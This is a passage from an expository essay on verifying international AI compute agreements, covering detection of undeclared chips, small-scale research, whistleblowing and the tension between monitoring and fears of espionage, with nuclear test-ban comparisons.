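Strong checks on declared chips do little good if a state can easily hide others. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If an agreement has a 90% chance of catching misuse of declared chips and a 20% chance of finding undeclared ones, a violator will use undeclared chips and face about a 20% chance of detection.

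Combining methods could raise that figure. If chip records and satellites each had a 30% chance of revealing an undeclared project, and insiders had a 20% chance, the combined chance would be 61%. In the earlier model, with a penalty of 100 for concealment, that would make honesty the better choice for a state that would lose 50 from exposure, but not for one that would lose 900. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the methods fail independently. A small, well-guarded project using old chips might escape all three.

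### Research on a few chips

The methods described so far work best against large training runs, but research into better ways of training can be much smaller. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

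An agreement could set a very low monitoring threshold and still miss much undeclared AI development. The lowest threshold among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared was 16 H100s, but satellite detection already becomes unreliable at sites hundreds of times larger.

However, developers report that many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger models, and some of the most important innovations help much more at large scale. A secret laboratory would therefore eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas were worth using. It might use declared chips, where inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods. They could also test new models for improvements that known research did not explain. Neither check would catch a state that did its research and training on hidden chips and kept the resulting model to itself.

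Secret research has also needed scarce experts. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch. He guesses that making such research a crime would cut total effort to 1–10% of its former level, but calls this speculative. Such a law would probably deter private researchers far more than scientists working on their government's orders.

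As AI takes over more of the research, a hidden project will need fewer people and so will have fewer potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues mention a possible substitute, requiring developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but whoever removed it would know about the violation and might report it.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

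Even if monitoring improves, states may not agree to it. Daley expects a cycle in which fear of spying leads one state to restrict access and its rival to demand more. Domestic opponents of an agreement can add to this cycle by using the remaining uncertainty to call for stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

Daley's main historical example is the negotiation of a nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly call the whole agreement unverifiable because nobody can rule out a hidden site with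 10,000 chips.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, even though they assume that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. They find that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules for computing in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Their main answer to the fear of spying is the neutral data centre, which would report only whether a state had complied.

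Daley doubts that this would solve the problem. A long series of such reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. He wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls "filterability". He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

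The optimists are more persuasive about declared data centres. One yes-or-no answer every few months reveals little, and the 1987 missile treaty dealt with a similar problem by allowing a sensor at a Soviet missile plant. Daley's argument is stronger for undeclared projects, because inspectors searching for one do not know in advance what they will find and so cannot limit themselves to yes-or-no questions. Interviews and surprise visits are the methods most likely to find a hidden laboratory, but they are also the most likely to reveal unrelated secrets.

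Chip tracking falls between the two, since inspectors can confirm that a chip is where it should be without learning what it computes. They would still learn where the state keeps its chips, which matters for military sites. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before the state moved them to undisclosed locations. If this worked, better monitoring could make agreement easier, contrary to Daley's fear.

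Daley proposes that experts from rival countries test the detection methods together before their governments settle on negotiating positions. Scientists spent two decades doing this with methods for detecting underground nuclear tests, and their work later helped shape the monitoring system for a comprehensive test ban. He thinks an AI version would have to produce results much faster. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a system designed to find sites with 10,000 chips would have to find sites with about 1,100 after two years.
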